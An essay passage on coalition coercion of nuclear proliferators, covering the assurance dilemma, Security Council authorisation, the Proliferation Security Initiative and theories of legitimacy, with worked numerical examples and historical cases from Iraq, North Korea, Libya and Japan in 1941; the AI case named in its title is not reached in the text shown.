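# Multilateral coercion against proliferators: legitimacy, effects on the target, and the case of a rogue AI project

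## What coalition pressure on a proliferator is and how it works

For decades states have tried, often together, to stop other states from building nuclear weapons, using UN sanctions, joint negotiations, export controls and occasionally war. Political scientists call this coercion, which means using threats or limited harm to make a government change course while leaving the choice to it. The usual target is a proliferator, a state that seeks weapons or a dangerous technology that others have agreed it should not have. For nuclear weapons, that agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and all its other members renounce the bomb and open their nuclear sites to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) counts at least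 twenty-one times that states have threatened sanctions or force to enforce these rules.

Does a proliferator feel less fear and take fewer gambles when thirty states make a demand together than when one great power makes the same demand alone? This matters because a government that expects to lose everything may rush to finish a bomb or start a war, which the pressure was meant to prevent. Historical cases are not a clean test, because large coalitions tend to form against governments that have already done something alarming.

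### Why a threat needs an assurance

In a classic illustration from 1966, the economist Thomas Schelling noted that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes the unspoken promise that the gunman won't shoot if the listener stops. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Pauly accordingly divides every coercive threat into a punishment, a demand and an assurance that the pressure will stop, and nothing worse will follow, if the target complies.

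A line of arithmetic makes the logic plain. Let a weapons programme be worth V to a government, and let the punishment cost it C. The government expects that punishment with probability p if it defies and with probability q if it complies. Defiance is then worth V − pC and compliance −qC, so complying pays only when

(p − q) × C > V.

Talk of "tougher sanctions" is nearly always about raising p or C, while assurance works by lowering q. If q equals p, the left side is zero and no punishment, however severe, makes compliance worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that V is 50, C is 100 and p is 0.9. At q = 0.2 the left side is 70 and the government gives way, but at q = 0.6 it is 30 and the government holds out. Doubling C to 200 does not help if it also persuades the government that its enemies mean to hurt it regardless, raising q to 0.8, because the left side then drops to 20.

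Steps that strengthen a coercer's threat tend to weaken its promise, a trade-off Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. As an example of a threat with no promise, he cites a senior Bush administration official who, when asked what Iran should learn from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, answered "Take a number." Assurances need not be perfect, though. Pauly grants that targets will accept a larger risk of punishment after complying in order to escape a more severe punishment. This is consistent with the formula, in which a small gap between p and q is enough when C is very large.

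Apartheid South Africa shows how q can rise without anyone intending it. The country faced both sanctions over its racial policy and pressure over its secret nuclear programme. According to Pauly's reading of their internal documents, its leaders concluded that giving way on the nuclear question would bring no relief while apartheid remained. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, until Congress passed comprehensive anti-apartheid sanctions. A coalition makes this problem worse because each member has its own demands and may have its own means of punishing the target.

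Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested part of the argument with a survey experiment. They gave a nationally representative sample of Americans an imaginary dispute with China, and varied both China's power and its record of leaving alone those who had yielded to it. More power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so. A record of restraint made the assurances more believable, and respondents were more willing to accept the demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. These were ordinary citizens imagining a crisis, whose reactions may differ from those of a cabinet deciding the fate of a weapons programme. Still, a coalition is stronger than any of its members, so the finding implies that, on power alone, its assurances should be less believable than theirs. If a coalition does reassure the target,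 the reason must be something other than its power, perhaps its members' ability to restrain one another.

*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, by Kydd and McManus, gives assurances less weight. In its model, threats are useful in most disputes, while assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them. Some of the disagreement with Pauly is about definitions, since Kydd and McManus mean explicit pledges and Pauly counts the promise implied in any conditional threat. But they also disagree about how often targets doubt that implied promise.

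### The forms a coalition takes

The most formal kind of coalition enforcement (pressure that several states apply jointly) goes through the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Article 41 then allows it to order measures short of force, such as a complete or partial break in trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. Article 42 allows blockades and operations by air, sea or land forces if the Council considers that milder measures have failed or would fail, so it need not try sanctions first.

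In January 1992 the president of the UN Security Council declared, on behalf of its members, that the spread of weapons of mass destruction is a threat to the peace. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Kittrie (2007) takes this as notice that the Council could sanction any proliferator, whether or not it had broken a treaty. That would cover India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT.

A Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, who are also the NPT's five nuclear powers. As the United Nations' *Voting System* page explains, a permanent member with doubts can abstain and let the text pass. A resolution can therefore pass with little support from the permanent members. Resolution 2504 of 2020 passed with one in favour and the other four abstaining, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* on the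 website The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

Much also depends on a resolution's verbs. Lawyers generally read "decides" as binding and "calls upon" as an appeal, according to Mutalov (2025) in *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*. When the Council responded to North Korea's missile tests in July 2006, Russia and China insisted on keeping any reference to Chapter VII out of resolution 1695 because, Mutalov writes, they feared the United States would use it as a basis for its own economic or military enforcement. If Council members can see authorisation (the Council's formal approval of enforcement) as a licence for the strongest among them, a target can too.

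The Council also has no army. Member states never concluded the agreements that would have given it troops, so, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, it authorises others to use force. Military enforcement therefore always falls to states that volunteer, usually called a "coalition of the willing", with or without the Council's permission. One such coalition fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 with a Council mandate, while another invaded Iraq in 2003 without a new vote for force.

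Negotiating groups are looser and cannot bind anyone by a vote, but they can bring together the governments that hold the sanctions and the governments that could offer relief. The P5+1, made up of the Security Council's five permanent members and Germany, bargained with Iran. China hosted the Six-Party Talks on North Korea from 2003 to 2008, with the United States, Russia, Japan and both Koreas taking part. The Six-Party statement of September 2005 took the form of a full coercive bargain, in which North Korea would abandon its nuclear programmes and return to the NPT, and the United States promised not to attack or invade it. The deal soon broke down, and Mutalov thinks this was partly because the parties wanted different things.

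Suppliers' export controls work differently, since they need no cooperation from the target. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and its guidelines govern what members sell and to whom. Paul (1996), in *Strengthening the Non-Proliferation Regime*, regards such controls as a kind of sanction because they usually fall on a select group of suspected states. According to a chapter described in Davenport's (2025) review of *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, sanctions may demonstrate a response, deter, constrain or coerce. A constraint slows a programme whether or not the target expects relief, but for the same reason it gives the target little to hope for.

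### How the Proliferation Security Initiative works

Interdiction, the stopping of cargoes in transit, is one of the constraints. President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) on 31 May 2003, and eleven states released its principles that September. By December 2025, 116 states had endorsed it, according to the PSI's *APER Joint Statement* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* notes that the initiative has no secretariat and creates no new law. An informal group of 21 participants plans its exercises.

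The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* relies on powers that states already have over their own ships, ports and airspace. Suppose a freighter carries centrifuge parts to a suspected state:

- If it sails under a participant's flag, that participant may board and search it on the high seas. It may also let another state do so, though it undertakes only to "seriously consider" giving consent.
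- In a participant's port or territorial waters, the local authorities may stop the ship, search it and seize the parts.
- If the parts travel by air, participants may order the aircraft to land for inspection while it crosses their territory, or refuse it passage beforehand.

A ship can get through if it flies the flag of a state unwilling to cooperate, keeps to the high seas and calls only at ports in such states. Gaps in membership therefore matter, and the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* includes neither China nor India.

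The group alone chooses its targets. A "state of proliferation concern" is one that the participants in an operation judge to be seeking or trading in such weapons. The principles describe no procedure by which a state could have that label removed, so interdiction alone gives it no assurance that the pressure will end if it complies.

### Many members, formal approval, or both

"Multilateral" can mean that many states take part or that an institution has approved the pressure, and a coalition can have one without the other. The PSI partners have both in the case of North Korea, where they have pledged to enforce Council resolutions 2375 and 2397. In October 2023, as the Council's restrictions on Iran's missile programme were about to expire, a group of PSI states announced in a *Joint Statement on UN Security Council Resolution 2231 Transition Day* that they would keep countering Iran's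 missile trade, even though the mandate behind those restrictions was lapsing. The Council can also approve action by just a few states, since Article 48 lets it assign the work to only some UN members.

The number of countries taking part can also mislead. Under unilateral enforcement, one state decides and leads, even if others obey. The United States can threaten foreign banks and companies with penalties for dealing with its target (secondary sanctions). Dozens of countries may then stop trading with the target without having agreed to anything, and the trade data look much as they would under a coalition.

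The size of a coalition and the approval behind it probably affect a target in different ways. Each state that joins removes a possible supplier, customer or friend, which makes the sanctions hurt more and leaves fewer ways around them. Approval has more effect on how the target interprets the demand. A text that many governments have negotiated may look less like one rival's pretext, and it may set out in writing what would end the sanctions. A coalition could therefore frighten a target through its size and reassure it through its mandate. Agreement among the members may also matter separately. In the book that Davenport reviews, a chapter on Pakistan finds that the threat of sanctions and the prospect of lifting them were both credible only when there was international consensus, though one country is slim evidence.

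### Recognising encirclement and desperation

Encirclement is a government's belief, which may be mistaken, that hostile states have cut off its partners, supplies and ways out. A government is desperate when it expects to lose so much by waiting or complying that a dangerous gamble looks better. A government can feel encircled for decades without taking such a gamble, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

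Leaders' public statements can be hard to interpret. In June 1994 the United States proposed UN sanctions on North Korea in stages, beginning with arms and cargo flights. A later stage would have cut off the roughly $1.8 billion that Koreans in Japan were sending home. North Korea answered that it would treat sanctions as an act of war and threatened to destroy Seoul in a "sea of fire". Paul attributes this response to a siege mentality, made worse by the loss of the Soviet Union and other allies at the end of the Cold War. He may well be right. But the sanctions never came, so the threat succeeded, and a calm government that bargained well would also have had reason to make it. Private records are better evidence where they exist. Pauly draws on the South African archives and on tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

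Secrecy is also ambiguous, because a government may hide its weapons work out of panic or prudence. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, Iraq stayed in the NPT while it spread a large weapons programme over unmarked sites, which is consistent with a government that fears another attack. Yet Paul also describes India, Israel and Pakistan hiding their weapons work simply to avoid sanctions.

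A sudden change in a programme's speed is more informative, because rushing is expensive and easy to detect. According to disclosures made in 1995, Iraq began a crash programme to build a bomb just after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when a confrontation was already under way. The cause is still hard to isolate, because Iraq faced both a UN embargo and the prospect of war with the United States in those months.

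It takes time to tell whether a government that refuses talks is desperate or bargaining. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, after the IAEA's board had demanded access to two more sites. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect, once negotiations had opened. When a government refuses talks and then resumes them in return for concessions, that suggests bargaining. Desperation becomes a convincing explanation when several signs of it appear together soon after the pressure rises, and when the government turns down offers it would earlier have accepted.

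### Two meanings of legitimacy

An actor has perceived legitimacy when others believe it has the right to enforce. It has normative legitimacy when it holds that right on good grounds, such as a fair procedure, equal treatment of like cases and measures proportionate to the danger. Formal authorisation guarantees neither. For example, a government under sanctions may accept that the UN Security Council followed its own rules and still resent a treaty under which five states keep the weapons that government must renounce.

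Paul contrasts the near-universal condemnation of Israel's raid on Osiraq with the approval or silence that met the coalition's attacks on Iraqi nuclear sites ten years later. The comparison is suggestive, but by 1991 Iraq had invaded a neighbour, which alone would have changed opinion. The comparison also covers only the reactions of onlookers. Their approval may decide whether they observe an embargo, but it does not establish that the government in Baghdad felt any safer.

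### The record since 1991

Before the Cold War ended, the Council had acted against only one proliferator, South Africa, on which it imposed an arms embargo in 1977. The main cases since then are few:

- Iraq, defeated over Kuwait, came under a Council order in 1991 to dismantle its weapons programmes under inspection.
- North Korea froze its plutonium production in a 1994 deal with the United States, tested a bomb in 2006, and met Council sanctions that grew much heavier in 2016 and 2017.
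- Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after talks with the United States and Britain.
- Iran, under Council sanctions from 2006, accepted limits in a 2015 agreement with the P5+1 that the United States left in 2018, and it entered 2026 under UN resolutions that PSI states described as "recently reapplied".

There are three competing views of what coalition pressure does to a target. The most hopeful is that a coalition frightens the target less than a single great power would, because its members restrain one another and because approval by others makes a hidden plan to destroy the target less likely. The second is that a coalition surrounds the target, because countries that might have traded with it or spoken up for it have joined its enemies. The third is that one strong state must do the enforcing, because a group of states with different interests can neither threaten convincingly nor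 deliver what it promises.

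## The case that a coalition looks less threatening than a single power

A government under pressure from one great power has to guess what that power wants. If the United States says it only wants a country's centrifuges dismantled, the government there has little reason to be reassured, because an American president planning to overthrow the government would say the same. On the hopeful view, a coalition gives the target better evidence of intentions than the coercer's word.

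A coalition may look less threatening than a single power because its members want different things, and many have reasons to fear the leading power's ambitions. A trading partner of the target, a nervous neighbour or a rival great power might join in to stop a bomb, but would not help a conquest that gave the leading power control of the region. If such states have agreed, the aim is probably limited to stopping the bomb. A target that concludes this expects to survive if it complies, so it has less reason to race for a weapon or strike first. The target's leader also loses less face by yielding to a world body than to an enemy.

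Most of this argument concerns q in the previous section's inequality, (p − q) × C > V, where q is the target's expectation that it will be punished even if it complies. Being able to save face lowers V, the value of holding out.

### Why approval from a divided body is informative

In *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), the political scientist Alexander Thompson begins by asking why the United States obtained the backing of the Security Council, NATO or both for virtually every intervention it undertook in the decade after 1990. A superpower doesn't need an international organisation's help to coerce a weak state, and seeking approval slows it down and limits its freedom to act.

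Thompson's answer comes from research on the US Congress. Legislators can't be experts on everything, so they rely on committees, and they learn most from a committee whose members disagree and hold views on both sides of the chamber's middle. An endorsement from both hawks and doves is more informative than one from a committee of hawks, which shows only that hawks like the bill. Thompson compares the Security Council to the mixed committee, because it has fifteen members from different regions, five of which can veto. He compares a "coalition of the willing" to the committee of hawks, because the states that join already agree with its leader. Support from thirty like-minded states therefore reveals little more than support from one. If coalitions do reassure, they do so through the diversity of their members, which the number of members measures poorly.

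Thompson considers two audiences, foreign leaders and foreign publics. Leaders know the policy options well but are unsure of the coercer's intentions, which they infer from the constraints it is willing to accept. Going through the Council limits the coercer's choices, forces it to bargain, delays it and exposes it to scrutiny afterwards. A state with aggressive plans would find these constraints harder to tolerate, so accepting them is a sign of modest aims. Publics know much less and use Council approval as a shortcut for judging whether the action serves anyone besides the coercer.

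His main case is the Gulf crisis. The Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after the invasion of Kuwait, and American and British warships were ready to enforce it. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wanted to act immediately against ships breaking the embargo. James Baker, the US secretary of state, feared losing Soviet support and persuaded President George H. W. Bush to wait. Ships passed through the blockade until the Council adopted a new resolution on 25 August. The United States had wanted the resolution to permit the "minimum use of force", a phrase that could cover almost anything. China, France and the Soviet Union insisted on measures commensurate with the circumstances.

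Before the Gulf War, the Soviet Union asked that Iraq be given until 31 January 1991 to withdraw, the Americans wanted a much earlier date, and they settled on 15 January. Bush worried that waiting would let the Iraqi army dig in and lead to more deaths. But by then the delay had won a great deal of support. In November, every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made Security Council approval a condition of backing an attack.

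Bush also stopped short of Baghdad, and later wrote that an occupation would have gone far beyond the UN resolutions. Thompson accepts that he had other reasons, including the cost of an occupation and fear of a power vacuum, so we can't tell from this case how much of his restraint came from the mandate.

### A pact on limits, and a duty to obey

Erik Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, observes that states since the Gulf War have behaved as if failing to win the Council's approval would harm them. He doubts that law or morality explains this. In his account, governments and citizens want political reassurance about the consequences of a war, and the Council provides it because its decisions reflect an agreement among the great powers on limits to the strongest one's use of force. Approval shows that an action stays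 within those limits. If the Council refuses, other states can treat the refusal as a shared signal that the action exceeds them, and coordinate their resistance.

The audience is again other governments and their publics. In Thompson's account, approval reveals what the coercer wants, while in Voeten's it also makes overstepping the limits riskier for the coercer, whatever it wants. That is more useful to a government wondering what will happen after it disarms. The protection is indirect, though, because the great powers made the pact to manage one another and would respond to a breach only if they cared enough about it.

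Ian Hurd's account is the only one of the three in which the target itself could be persuaded. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), Hurd asks why states follow rules when no world government enforces them. He distinguishes fear of punishment and self-interest from legitimacy, which he defines as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule or institution. A government that believed it ought to obey the Council would be inclined to comply even before weighing the consequences, whereas a demand from a great power acting alone would not create that inclination.

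But governments that build weapons in secret are unlikely to feel much of that pull either. A later article, *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (Hurd 2005), describes how Libya contested the UN sanctions imposed on it from 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya's government argued that the sanctions were illegitimate, using the Security Council's own language of due process and the presumption of innocence, and other states began to defect from the sanctions. In 1998 the United States and Britain accepted a compromise they had earlier rejected because, on Hurd's reading, they cared more about the Council's standing than about a hard line on Libya. Legitimacy here restrained the coercers at least as much as the target. This supports the hopeful view in an unexpected way, because a weak state can argue with a coalition that claims to act by right,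 while arguing is of little use against physical force.

Thompson doubts that legitimacy explains much of what happened over Kuwait. In 325 pages of speeches from four Council debates on Iraq, he found only one speaker, the Soviet representative, who applied the word approvingly to the Council or its resolutions. The test isn't very strong, because diplomats can rely on an institution's authority without naming it. He thinks both mechanisms were probably at work.

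### How much approval should change a target's mind

To illustrate what the information argument requires, suppose the target thinks there is a 50% chance that the coercer wants regime change and a 50% chance that its aims are limited. The target also believes that the Council approves coercion 80% of the time when the aims are limited and 30% of the time when the aim is regime change.

In a hypothetical set of 100 such confrontations, the coercer has limited aims in 50 and wants regime change in the other 50. The Council approves 40 of the first group and 15 of the second. Of the 55 approvals, 15 go to coercers that secretly want regime change, so a target that sees an approval should lower its estimate of the chance of regime change being the aim from 50% to 15/55, or about 27%. Of the 45 refusals, 35 involve regime change, so a target that sees a refusal should raise its estimate to about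 78%.

To see whether this would change the target's decision, take the earlier invented values for the programme's worth (V = 50), the punishment (C = 100) and the chance of punishment for defiance (p = 0.9). Assume also that a coercer seeking regime change punishes even a target that complies, while one with limited aims does not. Then q is the probability the target assigns to the coercer seeking regime change. The target complies when the value in the last column is above 50.

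| What the target has seen | Belief in regime change | (p − q) × C |
|---|---|---|
| No vote yet | 50% | 40 |
| Approval | 27% | 63 |
| Refusal | 78% | 12 |
| Approval by a Council that approves both aims equally often | 50% | 40 |

With these numbers, a target that would otherwise have held out complies if the Council approves the plan. If the Council approves both kinds of plan equally often, the target learns nothing from approval about which kind it faces, however many members vote in favor.

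In the table, the target's belief that the coercer wants regime change still averages 50% across approvals and refusals, so a vote can't make targets calmer overall. Approval lowers the belief and refusal raises it, and a coercer that asks, is refused and presses on regardless frightens its target more than if it had never asked. But the request may itself be informative. If half of the coercers who want regime change avoid the Council because of the costs that Thompson lists, while all those with limited aims go to it, approval lowers the belief to about 16%.

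### Whether the target draws the same conclusion

Thompson's signal concerns the coercer's intentions towards third parties, which he defines as states that are not targets. Proof that the United States would not dominate the Gulf did not show that Saddam Hussein would remain in power. A neighbour could be content with a coercer that destroyed the target and then withdrew.

A coalition should reassure its target only if it includes states with a stake in the target's survival. In 1990, Arab governments in the region opposed any war to topple Saddam, and France hoped to keep Iraq as a trading partner. Their consent was therefore some evidence to Saddam that his government would survive, which it would not have been if they had wanted him gone. Similarly, China's vote should reassure North Korea more than Japan's would, because China has a greater stake in the North Korean government's survival.

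Even in this favourable case, it is hard to show that the target was reassured. Iraq told the Council that the campaign was an attempt at domination, denounced the Council's actions as illegitimate and did not leave Kuwait by the deadline. Saddam's defiance doesn't refute the theory, because he may have believed the assurance but doubted the threat, or thought Kuwait worth a war. But most of the evidence that the signal was understood comes from bystanders, such as the Egyptian foreign minister, who said a day after the war began that its purpose was to liberate Kuwait and not to destroy Iraq.

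A deeper problem is that a state can reveal its aims without being bound to keep them. Thompson states that international organisations typically can't stop a powerful state from going back on its word, as the United States showed when it abandoned the UN route before invading Iraq in 2003. He considers this less important within a single episode of coercion. That may be true for an onlooker deciding whether to lend an airbase, but a government's decision to give up its weapons programme depends almost entirely on what it expects the coercer to do afterwards.

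Defenders of the hopeful view can answer with Voeten's argument that exceeding an agreed limit has consequences for the state that does it. In 1990 and 1991 almost forty countries sent personnel to the Gulf and others helped to pay, with $54 billion going to the United States. A leader who disregards the mandate risks losing that kind of help. In 2003, without a resolution, Turkey did not let American ground troops operate from its territory, and a Turkish diplomat told Thompson that UN authorisation would have changed public opinion enough to allow it. The invasion went ahead anyway. A target can reasonably conclude that a determined superpower will exceed the limit even when doing so loses it real support.

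North Korea is a harder case for this view. *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) sets out the policy version, in which states apply sanctions together and pair them with incentives such as security assurances and normal relations. It describes North Korea's leaders as isolated, vulnerable and threatened by American enmity and military deployments. The Six-Party statement of 2005 seemed to suit such leaders, since it included an American promise not to attack that China and Russia had helped to negotiate, yet North Korea tested a bomb thirteen months later. The UN Security Council passed its first sanctions resolution after the test and twenty more by early 2021. North Korea kept its weapons even though China or Russia could have vetoed any of these resolutions, which ought to have made the Council's endorsement informative.

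Millar and colleagues partly blame Washington for later applying pressure of its own. Another, simpler explanation is that North Korea feared American forces, and a Council vote to ban its coal exports neither authorises nor limits what those forces may do. China could support such a ban without knowing or caring much about American war plans. Thompson developed his argument about military intervention, where a yes vote is a serious matter, and left others to test whether it extends to economic pressure. Most proliferators face economic pressure, and they probably learn less from approval of sanctions than from approval of force.

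### Bought votes, dominant members and stretched mandates

Baker spent much of November 1990 collecting votes for the use of force and, according to Thompson, offered concessions and side-payments. If a coercer can buy approval whatever its aims, the target can infer nothing about those aims from the approval. In the invented example, suppose bribes raise the chance that the Council approves a coercer seeking regime change from 30% to 60%. After approval, the target then puts the probability that the coercer seeks regime change at about 43% instead of 27%. The left side of the inequality is 47, so the target holds out.

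Even if states sell their votes, the outcome should favour limited aims, because states that would lose by a conquest should demand more to permit it, and a great power can demand the most for withholding its veto. Concessions over wording, unlike cash, also change the policy. However, the target sees only the text of the resolution and has to guess at the private deals, and a frightened government will probably overestimate how much was traded.

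A dominant member also distorts the vote because governments that expect it to act regardless may vote yes to gain some influence over how it acts. Several Council members seem to have reasoned like this in 1990, when they pressed for a resolution on force so that they could affect the timing and scope of any fighting. Their votes showed that they preferred force with limits to force without them, which is weaker than agreement with the aim, though the resolution did put the limits in writing. The best evidence that the Council doesn't simply follow its strongest member is that it sometimes refuses. The United States and Britain wanted a resolution for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and failed to get one. That failure makes the 1990 approval more believable, because approval would mean nothing if the Council always gave it.

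After the vote, the coercer may also go further than the resolution allows. Later targets remember Libya in 2011, where a mandate to protect civilians ended with the fall of the government. Suppose a target thinks that one in five approved campaigns with limited aims will grow into regime change. In the example, this raises the number of regime-change campaigns from 15 to 23 of the 55 approved, so the target now puts the risk at about 42%. That is enough to cancel the reassurance from approval. The damage also spreads to later cases, since each new target estimates its risk from what happened to earlier ones. *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq* argues that lawless conduct by the permanent members can undermine the Council's own authority.

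States that feel cheated may insist on tighter wording next time, so that the resolutions they do approve reassure a target more. But they may also stop approving resolutions, which would leave the target without that reassurance.

### Whether yielding to the world is easier than yielding to a rival

The argument that a coalition lets a leader save face is the most intuitive part of the case, but it has the least evidence behind it. A leader who dismantles a programme under a UN resolution can claim to be honouring international law, whereas doing so at Washington's demand means surrendering to an enemy. The inspectors also need not be American.

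According to Thompson, governments that could not be seen to serve the United States during the Gulf crisis found it acceptable to support the UN, and even some that sympathised with Saddam for most of the crisis endorsed the UN sanctions. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, complained to Baker that he was being asked to approve American force against a long-standing Soviet ally, but Security Council resolutions let him describe the operation to his own public as a collective one. The parallel with a proliferator is only partial, because these leaders were joining a coalition and none of them was giving up anything comparable to a nuclear programme.

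Libya in 1998 is a closer case, because Libya was the target. Hurd writes that what it sought in the compromise was partly status and prestige, which is some evidence that the form of a settlement matters to the target apart from its terms. His account can't establish whether Libya would have refused the same terms from the United States alone.

If the effect is real, it could work without reassurance. In the invented example, the left side is 40 for a target that still puts the chance of regime change at 50%. That target complies if an honourable way out reduces the value of holding out from 50 to, say, 35.

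A coalition's demand could also be harder to accept than a single power's. A rival can make its demand in private and let the target present compliance as its own idea, whereas a Security Council resolution puts the accusation on public record. Because the permanent members all keep nuclear weapons, a nationalist audience may see little difference between submitting to the Council and submitting to Washington. Wide agreement can itself be humiliating. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, defended his part in the coalition against Iraq by telling Egyptians that Saddam was "one man against the world". This reassured them that they were not doing America's bidding, but it also accurately described how isolated Saddam's government had become.

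## The case that a coalition leaves the target surrounded

A government that has quarrelled with one great power can usually turn to another. Pakistan faced American sanctions over its nuclear programme, but China was willing to help it at certain periods, according to a chapter in the book that Davenport reviews. Such a partner supplies goods and money and may speak up for the target abroad. This support also lets the target bear the pressure and put off a decision.

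On the second of the three rival views, a coalition takes all of this away. The target may conclude from China's consent to sanctions that China has decided it can manage without the target's government, whereas on the hopeful view that consent is a sign of limited aims.

The target can also see the coalition's strength but has to guess at the coalition's aims, which may change after an election. A cautious government will therefore plan for what its opponents could do to it, and thirty states acting together can do more than one state alone. Consistent with this, Cebul and colleagues' survey experiment found that a stronger coercer's promises were less believable.

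### Waiting, complying or making a dash

The inequality used so far, (p − q) × C > V, compares defying with complying. To see how encirclement could be dangerous, we divide defiance into two options. A government can wait, continuing its programme slowly under sanctions, or it can dash for the weapon and hope to finish before anyone stops it.

In an invented example, a dash has a 30% chance of success. The government values success at 100 and loses 60 if the dash fails. The dash is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, so a government with a better option won't attempt it.

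If the sanctions leak, the government loses only 5 by waiting, so it waits. If a full coalition closes the leaks, the government loses 30 by waiting, and the dash becomes the better choice of the two. The government can also comply, but the value of complying depends on what the coalition offers and whether the government believes the offer. The table compares a fair way out, in which the government loses 8, with a poor one, in which it loses 40.

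| Sanctions | Way out | Wait | Dash | Comply | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | Fair | −5 | −12 | −8 | Waits |
| Leaky | Poor | −5 | −12 | −40 | Waits |
| Tight | Fair | −30 | −12 | −8 | Complies |
| Tight | Poor | −30 | −12 | −40 | Dashes |

In this example, leaky sanctions are safe but never produce compliance, even when the target is offered fair terms. Tight sanctions end the stalemate, with or without compliance. They are dangerous only if complying is worth less than −12 to the target, so a coalition that tightens its sanctions must also improve its offer and make the target believe it. The cases of Iraq and Libya bear on how hard that is.

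The example also assumes that tight sanctions don't change the dash's chance of success. A coalition that controls the supply of centrifuge parts might reduce that chance. Under tight sanctions, the target would rather wait if the chance is below about 19%; at 10%, the dash is worth −44. But if the target sees that its chance is 30% today and will be 10% next year, it has a reason to act immediately. Weakening the target slowly can therefore be more dangerous than weakening it at once.

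### A club that keeps the weapon for itself

The states that vote to punish a proliferator include the five whose nuclear privilege the proliferator threatens. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) includes this in its explanation of how the NPT works. Some scholars had described the treaty as a grand bargain, which most countries accept because they prefer a world with few nuclear states, and others as a cartel that the superpowers impose on everyone else.

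Coe and Vaynman combine the two accounts in a formal model. Most states comply willingly, but a few want the bomb whatever others do, and the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce those few. This was feasible only because there were so few of them. By acting together, the superpowers shared the burden, and neither could exploit the other. Coe and Vaynman find support for the model in the history of the NPT's negotiation and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules.

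They trace the collusion to self-interest. France and China had become more troublesome allies as they acquired the bomb, and the superpowers wanted no more like them. The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. He thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers' growing ability to destroy each other pushed them to cooperate. On either account, two bitter enemies shared an interest in keeping other states from the bomb, so a target that had hoped to play one off against the other would have found them on the same side.

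The permanent members of the Security Council disagree about most things, but all five benefit from keeping the number of nuclear states small. When they vote together against a proliferator, the target already knows that they want it disarmed, and the vote gives it little evidence of what they would do to it after it disarms. This weakens the hopeful view's claim that approval from a divided body is informative.

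Collusion explains the target's resentment better than its fear, however. A cartel that only wants to protect its monopoly gains nothing by attacking a state that has already disarmed. It may even protect that state, because it will also try to stop the state's rivals from getting the bomb. In the same forum, Hal Brands notes that this expectation about rivals is crucial to Coe and Vaynman's account of why states forgo the bomb. The target has more cause for suspicion if the rules seem to apply only to some countries. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Sarkar asks why the Chinese and Indian tests alarmed American policymakers about further proliferation in a way that the British and French tests and Israel's weapons never did. A government that thinks it is being targeted for its identity has little reason to believe that giving up the weapon will satisfy the coalition.

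### How Japan lost its oil

Japan in 1941 is the best-known case of a government that went to war when foreign powers cut off its supplies. Japan was a conqueror, not a proliferator, but it faced the three choices in the example. It seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, and its forces depended on foreign fuel. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that Japan imported 90% of its oil, 75 to 80% of that from the United States. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, was the only other convenient supplier that could meet its needs.

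The Americans tightened their trade restrictions gradually. They let their commercial treaty with Japan lapse in January 1940 and stopped selling the country high-octane aviation fuel that July. In September, the month Japan allied itself with Germany and Italy, they banned all exports of scrap iron. Steel, copper and other metals followed over the winter. President Franklin Roosevelt let ordinary oil exports continue because he believed a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies.

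Japan was meanwhile trying to buy more from the Dutch. In June 1941 its consul in Batavia, the colonial capital, advised Tokyo to accept the latest Dutch terms as the best it could hope for, according to a history reposted in Sheehan (2009), *Japanese Negotiators Recommend Acceptance of Dutch Proposals*. The terms offered less oil, rubber and bauxite than Japan wanted, and the talks ended that month without a deal. In the example's terms, the sanctions were still leaky, and waiting was painful but possible.

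In late July, Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, from which they could reach Malaya and the Dutch oilfields. Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States. He planned to go on licensing some oil sales, to keep a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could jerk from time to time. But the officials who controlled the licences, led by Dean Acheson at the State Department, wanted a total embargo and refused every application. When Roosevelt found out in August, he let their policy stand, for reasons that Record considers unclear. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets. Together, the three governments cut Japan's foreign trade by between half and three quarters.

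### "ABCD encirclement"

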